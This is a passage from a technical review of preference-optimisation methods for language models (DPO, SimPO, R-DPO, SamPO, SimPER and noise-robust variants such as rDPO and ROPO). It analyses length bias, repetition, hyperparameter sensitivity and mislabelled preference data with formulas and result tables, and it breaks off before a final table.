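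None of the experiments described here compares DPO, SimPO and ORPO on such a measure. Ren and Sutherland measured probabilities, Meng and colleagues examined answers, and Meta described what its developers saw. This evidence shows that preference training can lead to repetition and suggests several causes, but it can't establish which method causes the most repetition.

A fair comparison would need to control several things besides the training data:

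- Long answers reuse common phrases even when nothing is wrong with them, so the comparison should use passages of equal length.
- Code, tables and lists repeat themselves for good reasons and need separate scores.
- All models should choose their tokens in the same way. Meng and colleagues sampled tokens at random for AlpacaEval 2 but always took the most likely one for Arena-Hard, and a model with concentrated predictions has fewer chances to leave a loop under the second rule.
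- An average can hide rare failures, so the comparison should also report how many answers run to the length limit without an end marker.

Preference pairs could also reduce repetition, with a looping answer as the rejected response and a normal answer as the preferred one. The squeezing effect suggests that the source of the loops would matter. If the model being trained wrote them, it assigns their tokens high probability, and pushing them down should spread probability to alternatives, as in the last row of the four-token table. If the loops came from another model or from a program that copies sentences, the model being trained may already assign them low probability, and pushing them down could make its predictions even more concentrated.

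## Output length

Models often write longer answers after preference training, even when they don't repeat themselves. One cause is the training data, in which preferred answers tend to be longer than rejected ones. Another is DPO's loss, which sums log-ratios over tokens, so a long answer can have a larger reward than a short one. Changing the loss can remove this second cause, but it doesn't change the length bias in the data.

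### Length in the preference data

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues measured answer lengths in two widely used datasets. In HH-RLHF, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected answers 75.7, a difference of only 5%. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. Yet after DPO training, Pythia-2.8B wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Answers grew most when β was small.

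To explain the mismatch, Park and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward with answer length. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward on answers the trained model wrote. They conclude that the implicit reward is unreliable for texts unlike the training data and that the policy drifts towards long answers that this reward scores too highly, much as an RLHF policy can drift towards answers that a separate reward model scores too highly.

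However, some of this correlation between length and implicit reward would arise even if length played no part in training. When a policy generates an answer, the expected log-ratio at each token is the KL divergence between its prediction and the reference model's, which is never negative. A longer answer adds up more of these terms, so its implicit reward tends to be higher. The result therefore doesn't separate the influence of the training data from the effect of summing over more tokens.

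### Adding up log-ratios

Written out token by token, DPO's implicit reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})} = \beta\,|y|\,a(y)$$

where $a(y)$ is the average log-ratio per token. The gap between the answers is then $h = |y_w|\,a(y_w) - |y_l|\,a(y_l)$. Suppose that one answer in a pair has 200 tokens and the other has 100.

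| Average log-ratio, preferred | Average log-ratio, rejected | Gap if the preferred answer is longer | Gap if the preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +10 | −10 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +30 | +30 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −10 | +10 |

In the first row, the policy has raised the probability of both answers equally per token, so it has learned nothing about which is better. DPO still records a gap of 10 in favour of the longer answer. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a cause of verbosity in its own right. In this account, DPO overestimates the reward of long preferred answers and underestimates that of short ones, so the long ones contribute more to training.

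The other rows show that this depends on whether each answer has gained or lost probability. When the preferred answer has gained probability and the rejected one has lost it, only the total number of tokens matters. When both have lost probability, as in likelihood displacement, the bias reverses. A larger gap lowers a pair's gradient weight. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.27 for a gap of +10 and 0.73 for a gap of −10. In the first row, the overestimated reward therefore reduces the influence of the pair with the long preferred answer.

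The direction of the training step gives a better explanation. A preferred answer of 200 tokens contributes 200 upward pushes, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens contributes 100 downward pushes. Each token before the end marker also continues the answer, so training raises the probability of continuing more often than it lowers it. The model also learns not to stop where the rejected answer stopped. Raheja and Pochhi likewise note that the DPO gradient encourages verbosity if preferred answers are systematically longer. If this explanation is right, the sum amplifies a bias in the data, which may explain how differences of 5% and 8% could have such a large effect.

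### R-DPO

Park and colleagues developed R-DPO to counter this growth. They subtracted a length penalty, $\alpha|y|$, from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated DPO's derivation. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, each extra token multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{-0.1}$, a reduction of about 10%. Solving for the reward and taking the difference between the rewards of the two answers in a pair gives the R-DPO loss.

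The length penalty acts like a separate learning rate for each training pair. With α = 0.01, it lowers the starting gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and raises the weight to 0.73 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter.

On both datasets, R-DPO kept answers much closer in length to the SFT model's than plain DPO did. At the same β, the two methods' win rates (how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's) showed no statistically significant difference. It is fairer to compare models that write answers of similar length. Plain DPO needed β = 0.5 to produce answers as short as R-DPO's at smaller values of β, and R-DPO's win rates were then higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The R-DPO models had also moved further from the reference model. A large β shortens answers by limiting every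 kind of change to the policy, whereas R-DPO can limit length while allowing other changes.

Park and colleagues also tracked training over two passes through HH-RLHF with β = 0.1. Within the first tenth of a pass, DPO's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its win rate peaked at that point and didn't improve again, although length and KL divergence continued to rise. With the length penalty, the win rate rose steadily and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. They suspect that plain DPO quickly learned to match GPT-4's bias towards long answers and then failed to learn subtler differences in quality.

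Meng and colleagues later found smaller benefits. In four settings on AlpacaEval 2, R-DPO's answers were 1–10% shorter than DPO's. Its length-controlled win rate was higher in three settings, by at most 2.3 points, and lower in the fourth. A stronger length penalty, set by α, would presumably have shortened the answers more, but the best α varies with the data, and the penalty applies even when the extra content makes a longer answer better.

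### SamPO

Lu and colleagues proposed to remove the dependence on length from the reward itself. Their method, SamPO, compares the same number of tokens from each answer:

1. Compute the log-ratio of every token in both answers.
2. Count the tokens in the shorter answer.
3. Draw that many tokens at random from the longer answer, each with equal probability, and keep all the tokens of the shorter one.
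4. Add up the log-ratios of the selected tokens for each answer and put the two sums into the DPO loss.

For the pair in the first row of the table above, SamPO samples 100 of the 200 tokens in the longer answer. Both sums are then 10, so the gap is zero whichever answer is preferred.

Lu and colleagues rejected averaging, which is simpler, because it smooths out differences between tokens. But the average gap over many random draws is $\min(|y_w|,|y_l|)\,\big(a(y_w)-a(y_l)\big)$, so SamPO resembles averaging with some added noise. Their averaging version multiplies the same difference by the mean of the two lengths (150 for this pair) instead of the shorter length (100). That is equivalent to a larger β, so sampling may not explain all of the difference between the two versions' results.

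The experiments trained Tulu2-13B and Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and measured average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 in tokens. When training is repeated in rounds, the latest policy becomes the reference model for the next round.

| Method | Tulu2-13B, tokens | Tulu2-13B, length-controlled win rate (%) | Llama3-8B-Instruct, tokens | Llama3-8B-Instruct, length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
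| Before preference training | 262 | 10.0 | 421 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0 | 422 | 23.2 |
| DPO, repeated rounds | 400 | 14.2 | 403 | 25.5 |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.4 | 377 | 27.4 |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8 | 375 | 31.3 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6 | 375 | 32.0 |
| SamPO, repeated rounds | 347 | 17.5 | 377 | 35.1 |
| Averaging version | 283 | 14.5 | – | – |

Lu and colleagues found that DPO lengthened Tulu2-13B's answers by 40–45%, a range that includes an earlier public DPO version of the same model. Repeated rounds raised the increase to 53%. One likely reason is that a new reference model resets all implicit rewards to zero, so every pair regains its full influence. Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers stayed about the same length after training on the same data, so biased data doesn't always lead to longer answers. Lu and colleagues attribute this stability to Meta's extensive earlier preference training. Llama3's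 answers were also much longer to begin with.

DPO lengthened Tulu2-13B's answers by 110 tokens, and SamPO lengthened them by 77. If SamPO removes the effect of the sum, about 70% of the growth under DPO must have another cause, most obviously the data. This estimate is rough because SamPO also leaves tokens out of each step. With Pythia-2.8B, SamPO's answers on HH-RLHF were less than half as long as DPO's (113 tokens against 250), but its Reddit summaries were longer (70 against 54).

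In another experiment, Lu and colleagues showed more directly that the loss matters. They trained Tulu2-13B separately on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following. When preferred answers were longer, DPO averaged 51.0% and SamPO 50.8%. When they were shorter, DPO averaged 40.6%, nine points below the starting model, while SamPO averaged 49.7%.

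Whether the chosen or the rejected answer is longer can by itself determine whether DPO training succeeds. Lu and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse to underestimated rewards, but likelihood displacement may also explain it. When rejected answers are longer, DPO pushes down the probabilities of more tokens than it pushes up, and Razin and colleagues found that the pairs most prone to displacement often had a longer rejected answer.

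### SimPO's answers are not always shorter

SimPO's length normalisation removes the effect of summing log-probabilities over tokens. The rank correlation between answer length and average log-probability is 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which is close to the SFT model's value. Meng and colleagues conclude from these correlations that normalisation prevents the policy from exploiting length.

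The correlation describes the probabilities a model assigns to existing answers. Meng and colleagues caution that it doesn't fully reflect how much the model writes, and they report that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. The average lengths in characters on AlpacaEval 2 support this.

| Setting | SFT | DPO | SimPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,868 | 1,827 |
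| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,193 | 3,245 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,795 | 2,495 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,825 | 2,166 |

SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings, and on Mistral-Base they were twice as long as the SFT model's. Dividing by length removes the extra reward a long answer gets from summing over tokens, but if the preferred answers are longer, the policy still learns to imitate them. CPO has neither length normalisation nor a reference model, and its answers were the longest in every setting except Mistral-Base.

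Most of the growth under DPO occurred in the two Base settings, which the data may partly explain. According to Meng and colleagues, preferred answers were markedly longer than rejected ones in the Mistral-Base data, but similar in length in the Mistral-Instruct data, which the model itself generated. Adding length normalisation to DPO helped significantly on Mistral-Base but not on Mistral-Instruct. This would be expected if DPO's sum over tokens mainly amplifies a length bias in the data.

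### The costs of dividing by length

Length normalisation changes how strongly training pushes each token. In SimPO, the push on a token is proportional to $\beta/|y|$, so a token in a preferred answer of 50 tokens gets four times the push of one in a preferred answer of 200. Training might therefore favour short preferred answers. Rejected answers have the opposite problem, because padding a bad answer weakens the downward push on its mistakes. A mistake in a rejected answer of 400 tokens gets an eighth of the push it would get in one of 50.

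Lu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for the first concern. After SimPO training on HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 after DPO. In one case, the dataset's preferred answer offered to give the user some links, while the SimPO model just wrote "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time. The model's summaries of Reddit posts averaged 32 tokens. Some were ungrammatical, and the summaries won only 33% of comparisons.

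SimPO produced long answers after training on UltraFeedback, so it has no general bias towards brevity. HH-RLHF contains many very short replies, and each token in a 10-token reply has twenty times the weight of a token in a 200-token one. That could explain the collapse, although a small model and unsuitable settings could also have caused it. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) also found opposite length trends on two datasets, most clearly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and concluded that the combination of data and model can make answers too long or too short.

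Other tests give mixed results on whether normalisation improves quality. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding it to a variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. But the paper notes that normalisation in effect reduces β. For an answer of 200 tokens, averaging with an unchanged β of 0.1 is like using a summed reward with β = 0.0005. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small language model trained with length-normalised DPO and β = 5, which corresponds to a more usual 0.025 for an answer of the same length. A comparison that adds normalisation without retuning β therefore also tests the effect of a lower β.

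Removing length normalisation sometimes harms SimPO less than Meng and colleagues found. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), SimPO without it still reached length-controlled win rates of 30.5% and 42.4% on AlpacaEval 2. The harm probably depends on the model and its tuning.

Normalisation is most justified when output lengths vary for reasons unrelated to quality. *TAB-PO* (2026) gives the example of extracting structured records from documents, where a correct output may contain one record or many. Without normalisation, long outputs dominate training because they contain more tokens, even if the short ones involve harder decisions.

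Researchers have studied the concern about long rejected answers mainly in reinforcement learning. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Its standard form also divides by each answer's length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains, as Liu and colleagues had earlier, that this division reinforces short correct answers more than long ones and penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. Training only on correct answers therefore tends to shorten output, and training only on wrong answers lengthens it. However, the paper's trends in performance stayed the same in repeat experiments with a version of GRPO that corrects this bias.

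One alternative, used in DAPO, is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group. This gives each token equal influence, rather than each answer, so long answers regain their larger influence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) presents this as a response to the bias towards short answers. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that weighting tokens equally helped base models but did little for models that had already been through alignment training.

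### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps before they answer, often at great length. To shorten these reasoning traces, developers often use preference pairs in which the shorter trace is preferred. This reverses the usual bias in preference data towards longer responses.

Length differences are much larger here than in chat data. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) compares what DPO and SimPO require before the preferred answer's reward exceeds the other's by a chosen amount $m$:

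$$\text{DPO:}\quad h > \frac{m}{\beta} \qquad\quad \text{SimPO:}\quad \bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l > \frac{\gamma+m}{\beta}$$

Here $h$ is again the gap in log-ratios, and $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ are the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. Suppose the preferred trace has 1,000 tokens, the rejected trace has 4,000, and both start at an average of −0.3. With $m$ = 2 and β = 0.1, DPO needs the gap in total log-probability to widen by 20, or 0.004 per token when spread over all 5,000 tokens. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) used SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1 to shorten reasoning. With those settings and the same $m$, the averages must differ by 1.5. The preferred trace's average can rise by at most 0.3, because a log-probability can't exceed zero, so the rejected trace's average must fall by at least 1.2, which is 4,800 in total. Settings that suit short chat answers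 can therefore require very large changes in long traces.

*ChainPrune* (2026) reports a failure of this kind of training. Its pairs came from the reference model, and the preferred trace was always shorter. DPO and SimPO often lowered the probability of both traces, and reasoning accuracy fell. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of the data and the small differences between the two traces. Displacement occurred even with SimPO, whose division by length should make it less likely when the preferred answer is shorter. Adding an NLL term to DPO generally maintained or improved accuracy in mathematics while still saving tokens.

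Average length can also hide which answers became shorter. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, SimPO shortened wrong answers to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K far more than correct ones, but on the harder MATH dataset it shortened both by similar amounts. A drop in average length on easy problems may therefore come largely from wrong answers, so it is weaker evidence that the model solves problems more efficiently.

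Normalising rewards can make a mild explicit length penalty act like a strong one. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength α. If every sampled answer is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12. Methods such as GRPO usually subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which gives the shortest answer a score of √3 whatever the value of α. In the paper's test of this normalisation, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy fell sharply, so its method leaves out the division.

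Choosing more carefully what to shorten gave better results. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that abandon a promising line of reasoning and wander through others. They split each trace wherever the model changed direction, which they identified from phrases such as "alternatively" and spikes in the model's uncertainty. They then made the model continue from each line of reasoning without words such as "wait" or "but". If the continuation reached the correct answer, it became the preferred answer and the rest of the original trace became the rejected one. They trained the model on these pairs with SimPO's loss.

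| Model | Average change in tokens (%) | Average change in accuracy (points) | Change in tokens on coding (%) | Change in accuracy on coding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −30.0 | +1.9 | −23.8 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −34.5 | +4.0 | −20.8 | +11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −19.3 | +2.3 | −21.0 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −20.4 | +2.9 | −15.9 | +3.3 |

The training data contained only mathematics, so the shorter traces on coding problems suggest that the models learned to reason more briefly in general. The evidence for shorter traces is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy, because two of the four benchmarks were run only once and a third has 30 problems. Peng and colleagues chose SimPO's loss because DPO is sensitive to differences in length, but their main comparison was with untrained models and methods that intervene during generation. That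 comparison can't separate the effect of length normalisation from the effect of the preference pairs, in which every preferred continuation led to a correct answer.

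## Sensitivity to training settings and mislabelled data

Most published comparisons of preference optimisation methods report each method's best run after a search over settings such as the learning rate and β. A developer who can do only a few runs also needs to know how well a method performs with reasonable but untuned settings. Suppose methods A and B reach the same top score, but only 5% of settings work well for A and 25% for B. Four random trials would have a 19% chance of finding a good setting for A and a 68% chance for B. With 50 trials, the chances rise to 92% and almost 100%, so a large search hides most of the difference.

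### A grid search on Phi-3 Medium

Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO across a wide range of settings on Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. They trained it on SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from HH-RLHF, so the test data differed somewhat from the training data. They started all runs from an SFT model, which they had also chosen by a search.

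Each method was tested with one and three passes through the data and learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. These settings were combined with five values of β for DPO, six for LN-DPO, and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. A separate reward model scored the answers. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours, or two weeks on the whole 256-GPU cluster. The table compares the best run of each method.

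| Measure | DPO | LN-DPO, relative to DPO | SimPO, relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Mean length (tokens) | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| Win rate against the dataset's preferred answers | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Win rate against the SFT model's answers | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |

At their best, the three methods produced answers of similar quality, though the answers differed much more in length. SimPO's small lead in quality is weak evidence that it is better, because its search covered almost five times as many combinations of settings as DPO's, which gave it more chances of a lucky run.

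The shorter answers also explain part of the drop in KL divergence, which Ahrabian and colleagues calculated as a sum of differences in log-probability. Dividing the KL divergence by mean answer length gives about 0.46 per token for DPO, 0.40 for LN-DPO and 0.47 for SimPO. By this rough measure, SimPO's best model moved about as far from the SFT model per token as DPO's.

DPO did worse against SimPO when Ahrabian and colleagues looked beyond each method's best run. DPO's answers beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time in the comparison of best runs, but 44.3% of the time in the comparison of runs at the 75th percentile, which score higher than three quarters of each method's runs. Ahrabian and colleagues call this decline sharp, although about three percentage points is a modest change. SimPO and LN-DPO also had higher average scores than DPO across all settings, which supports their conclusion.

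KL divergence showed the opposite pattern. DPO's best run had a higher KL divergence than the best runs of the other two methods, but across the best 10% of each method's runs, DPO had the lowest. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute this to many DPO runs failing to learn much beyond the SFT model. A low KL divergence is therefore a good sign only if the answers have also improved.

The choice of grid may exaggerate DPO's instability. DPO's β varied by a factor of 50, while SimPO's varied by a factor of only 2.5, from 1.0 to 2.5. A wider range is likely to include more poor settings even if the two methods are equally sensitive. Ahrabian and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying they widened the ranges until performance levelled off or became extremely variable. The spread in their distributions also includes chance differences between runs, because each point is one combination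 of settings.

Their results suggest starting values for each method. Lower values of β gave DPO higher scores but made the results more variable, and 0.05 was the best compromise. LN-DPO did best with β between 1.0 and 2.0. They consider SimPO the best of the three methods to try first, and recommend a β of 1.0 or 1.5 with a γ of about 1.2. They would choose LN-DPO where losing existing abilities is a concern, because it keeps a reference model, but they did not test whether it preserves those abilities better.

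### Do SimPO's settings transfer between models?

A method can tolerate small changes in its settings on one model and still need different settings on another. Meng and colleagues tuned SimPO separately for each of their four main models. The last column of the table gives the margin per token, γ divided by β.

| Model | Learning rate | β | γ | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
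| Mistral-Instruct | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |

The values of β are similar, but the margins differ. On Mistral-Base, the preferred answer reaches the margin when its typical token is 2.2 times as probable as the rejected answer's, compared with 1.13 times on Mistral-Instruct. This fits the earlier finding that removing the margin lowered Mistral-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score much less than Mistral-Base's.

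Meng and colleagues later advised developers to keep the ratio of γ to β between 0.25 and 0.4, a range that contains none of the four ratios in the table. They also describe γ as less important than the other settings and the learning rate as the most important, because too high a rate can make the output incoherent.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, disagree about γ. They trained several models with SimPO at different values of γ and report that MT-Bench scores depended strongly on it. However, MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it separates methods poorly. In their main results, DPO and SimPO tie on MT-Bench for each of four models, although SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 4 to 6 points higher. Some of the variation with γ may therefore be due to chance.

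Their own method, SimPER, removes β and γ from the loss. With $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ as the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -e^{\bar\ell_w} + e^{\bar\ell_l}$$

Each exponential is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The gradient of $e^{\bar\ell}$ is $e^{\bar\ell}$ times the gradient of $\bar\ell$, so the downward push on a rejected answer weakens as the answer becomes less likely. If the rejected answer's average log-probability falls from −0.85 to −3, this factor drops from 0.43 to 0.05. SimPO applies the same weight to both averages, so it does not separately reduce the push on the rejected answer in this way.

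On the four models, SimPER's length-controlled win rates were 0.9 to 5.7 points higher than SimPO's. On GSM8K, Llama-3-Base scored 51.0% with SimPER and 31.5% with SimPO. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics to smaller falls in the probability of preferred answers.

SimPER still needs some tuning. Xiao and colleagues searched over four learning rates for every method. For SimPO, they also searched two values of β and six of γ, which makes 48 combinations against SimPER's four. Both averages inside the exponentials of SimPER's loss could also be multiplied by a tunable factor, which SimPER in effect fixes at 1.

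Ahrabian and colleagues tested one model on one dataset and found that results varied little for γ between 0.5 and 1.6. This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' finding that the best γ changed from model to model, since their value for Mistral-Instruct lies outside that range.

The effect of the margin also depends on the benchmark. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, trained models with SimPO's loss plus a supervised term on a third, "gold" answer. Raising the margin markedly improved scores on GSM8K, barely changed them on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro and, at high values, substantially lowered them on Arena-Hard. A margin that works well for mathematics may work poorly for chat.

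To settle the question, researchers would need to train several models on the same grid of β and γ values and score them on the same benchmarks. They would also need to repeat some runs, changing only the random seed, to check whether the effect of γ is larger than the variation between seeds.

### The starting model and the amount of data

The choice of SFT model also affects results, and it can matter more than the preference loss. Saeidi and colleagues ran DPO on 10,000 preference pairs each time, after SFT on different amounts of data. The final model scored 36.7% on GSM8K with 10,000 SFT examples, 49.8% with 20,000, and 46.8% with 40,000. In their main 10,000-example comparison, excluding the methods they proposed, no two preference methods differed by more than about four points on GSM8K.

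The ranking of DPO and SimPO also changed with dataset size. DPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with 10,000 examples (6.1% against 4.4%), but SimPO scored higher with 20,000 (5.1% against 2.0%). The SFT data grew along with the preference data, so the reversal doesn't isolate the effect of more preference pairs.

The best β also depends on the starting model. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) added rejected answers from HH-RLHF to the SFT data and left the preference pairs for DPO unchanged. The more rejected answers the SFT data contained, the lower the best β was. This supports Meng and colleagues' suggestion that staying close to a weak reference model does more harm than good, at least for DPO.

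### How flipped labels change DPO's optimum

Developers choose the training settings, but they often can't control errors in the preference labels. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found noise in 20–40% of preference labels, whether people or language models supplied them. It analyses the simplest kind of error, in which each label has the same probability η of being wrong.

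Let $P^*$ be the true probability that labellers prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$. Liang and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises the average DPO loss on the noisy labels predicts this preference with probability

$$P_\eta = P^* + (1 - 2P^*)\,\eta$$

The formula adds the probabilities of the two ways $y_1$ can be labelled as preferred. Either labellers prefer it and the label is correct, which has probability $P^*(1-\eta)$, or they prefer $y_2$ and the label is wrong, which has probability $(1-P^*)\eta$. If 90% of labellers prefer $y_1$ and 20% of labels are wrong, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The table also gives the gap in log-ratios, $h$, that produces each prediction at β = 0.1.

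| Labels flipped | Prediction if $P^*$ = 0.90 | Gap $h$ | Prediction if $P^*$ = 0.60 | Gap $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 22.0 | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 10.5 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.8 |

Mislabelled data weakens the policy's preference for the right answer but doesn't reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Clear preferences weaken the most, and pairs on which labellers are evenly split are unaffected.

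This result assumes that each pair has enough labels for the correct and incorrect ones to balance out. With only one label per pair, as in a typical dataset, DPO has no finite optimum, so training on a wrong label keeps widening the gap in favour of the worse response.

DPO's gradient weight makes the effect of mislabelled pairs worse, because the weight is large when the model's ranking contradicts the label, whichever of the two is wrong. If the model has learned from other pairs to favour the better answer with a scaled gap of 3, a correct label gets a weight of 0.05 and a wrong one gets 0.95.

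### Four ways to correct for wrong labels

The remedies mainly change how strongly training responds to a pair that contradicts the model. Let $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta h)$ be the DPO loss with the label as recorded and $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta h)$ the loss with the label reversed.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) is an early approach that treats every label as wrong with probability ε:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+ + \varepsilon\,\ell_-$$

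The loss is lowest when the model predicts the recorded preference with probability 1 − ε, so the gap stays finite. But the model also learns less from correct labels.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead. Their method, rDPO, uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+ - \varepsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If ε is the true error rate, the rDPO loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean data. For example, a pair might have a DPO loss of 0.127 under the correct label and 2.127 under the wrong one. With ε at 0.2, its rDPO loss is −0.540 if the label is correct and 2.794 if it is wrong. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average 0.127, the DPO loss under the correct label. Ordinary DPO would average 0.527 at the same error rate.

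Chowdhury and colleagues prove that when a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error in the policy learned by rDPO is larger than with DPO on clean labels by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − 2ε). rDPO therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 2.8 times as much when 20% of labels are wrong and 25 times when 40% are. The proof assumes a simplified policy with bounded parameters, an SFT model whose answers cover the possible responses well, and a known error rate.

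The bound on the parameters is important because, with one label per pair, subtracting $\varepsilon\ell_-$ lets the rDPO loss fall towards minus infinity as the gap grows. Underestimating ε leaves some of the bias in place, while overestimating it encourages unlimited gaps on clear-cut pairs even when the data contain many labels.

Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues developed, requires no estimate of the error rate. It gives more weight to pairs whose labels agree with the model:

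$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta'\log\,\operatorname{mean}\big[e^{-\ell_+/\beta'}\big]$$

The mean is over the pairs in the data, or in practice the pairs in a batch. A smaller β′ puts more of the weight on pairs that the model already ranks in the labelled order. At the default of β′ = 1, minimising the loss maximises the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels.

ROPO changes the loss and also removes suspicious pairs. Its loss combines DPO's with a term that levels off for strongly contradicted labels:

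$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[\ell_+ + \alpha\,\sigma(-\beta h)\big]$$

After a round of training, ROPO drops the pairs with the highest loss, which made up 20% of the data in the main experiments. The model writes several new answers to the prompt from each dropped pair. ROPO pairs the two original answers, as preferred answers, with the new ones, as rejected answers, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. Training then resumes on the revised data.

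The next table compares the gradient weights for a pair whose label matches the model's ranking, one whose responses the model ranks equally, and one whose label contradicts the model's ranking. It uses ε = 0.2 and α = 14, and the Dr. DPO batch contains only these three pairs.

| Method | Label agrees ($\beta h$ = 3) | Undecided ($\beta h$ = 0) | Label contradicts ($\beta h$ = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
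| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| cDPO | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| ROPO | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

rDPO adds the same amount to every weight, so it pushes harder on wrong labels as well as correct ones and relies on the correct ones being more common. Dr. DPO and ROPO reduce the influence of contradicted labels. They therefore depend on the model already being right about most pairs, and they may also ignore a correct label that would have fixed a real mistake.

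### Results with artificial errors

Researchers test these methods by flipping labels at random in existing datasets. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels. A classifier rated how positive the reviews were, and DPO trained on clean data scored 0.99. After 1,000 steps on the noisy data, rDPO also scored 0.99, while DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO scored 0.83. The task suits rDPO well because the errors were purely random and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

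Liang and colleagues found much smaller benefits from rDPO in a broader test. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the results. The table gives win rates against an older OpenAI model for UltraFeedback and against the dataset's preferred summaries for Reddit.

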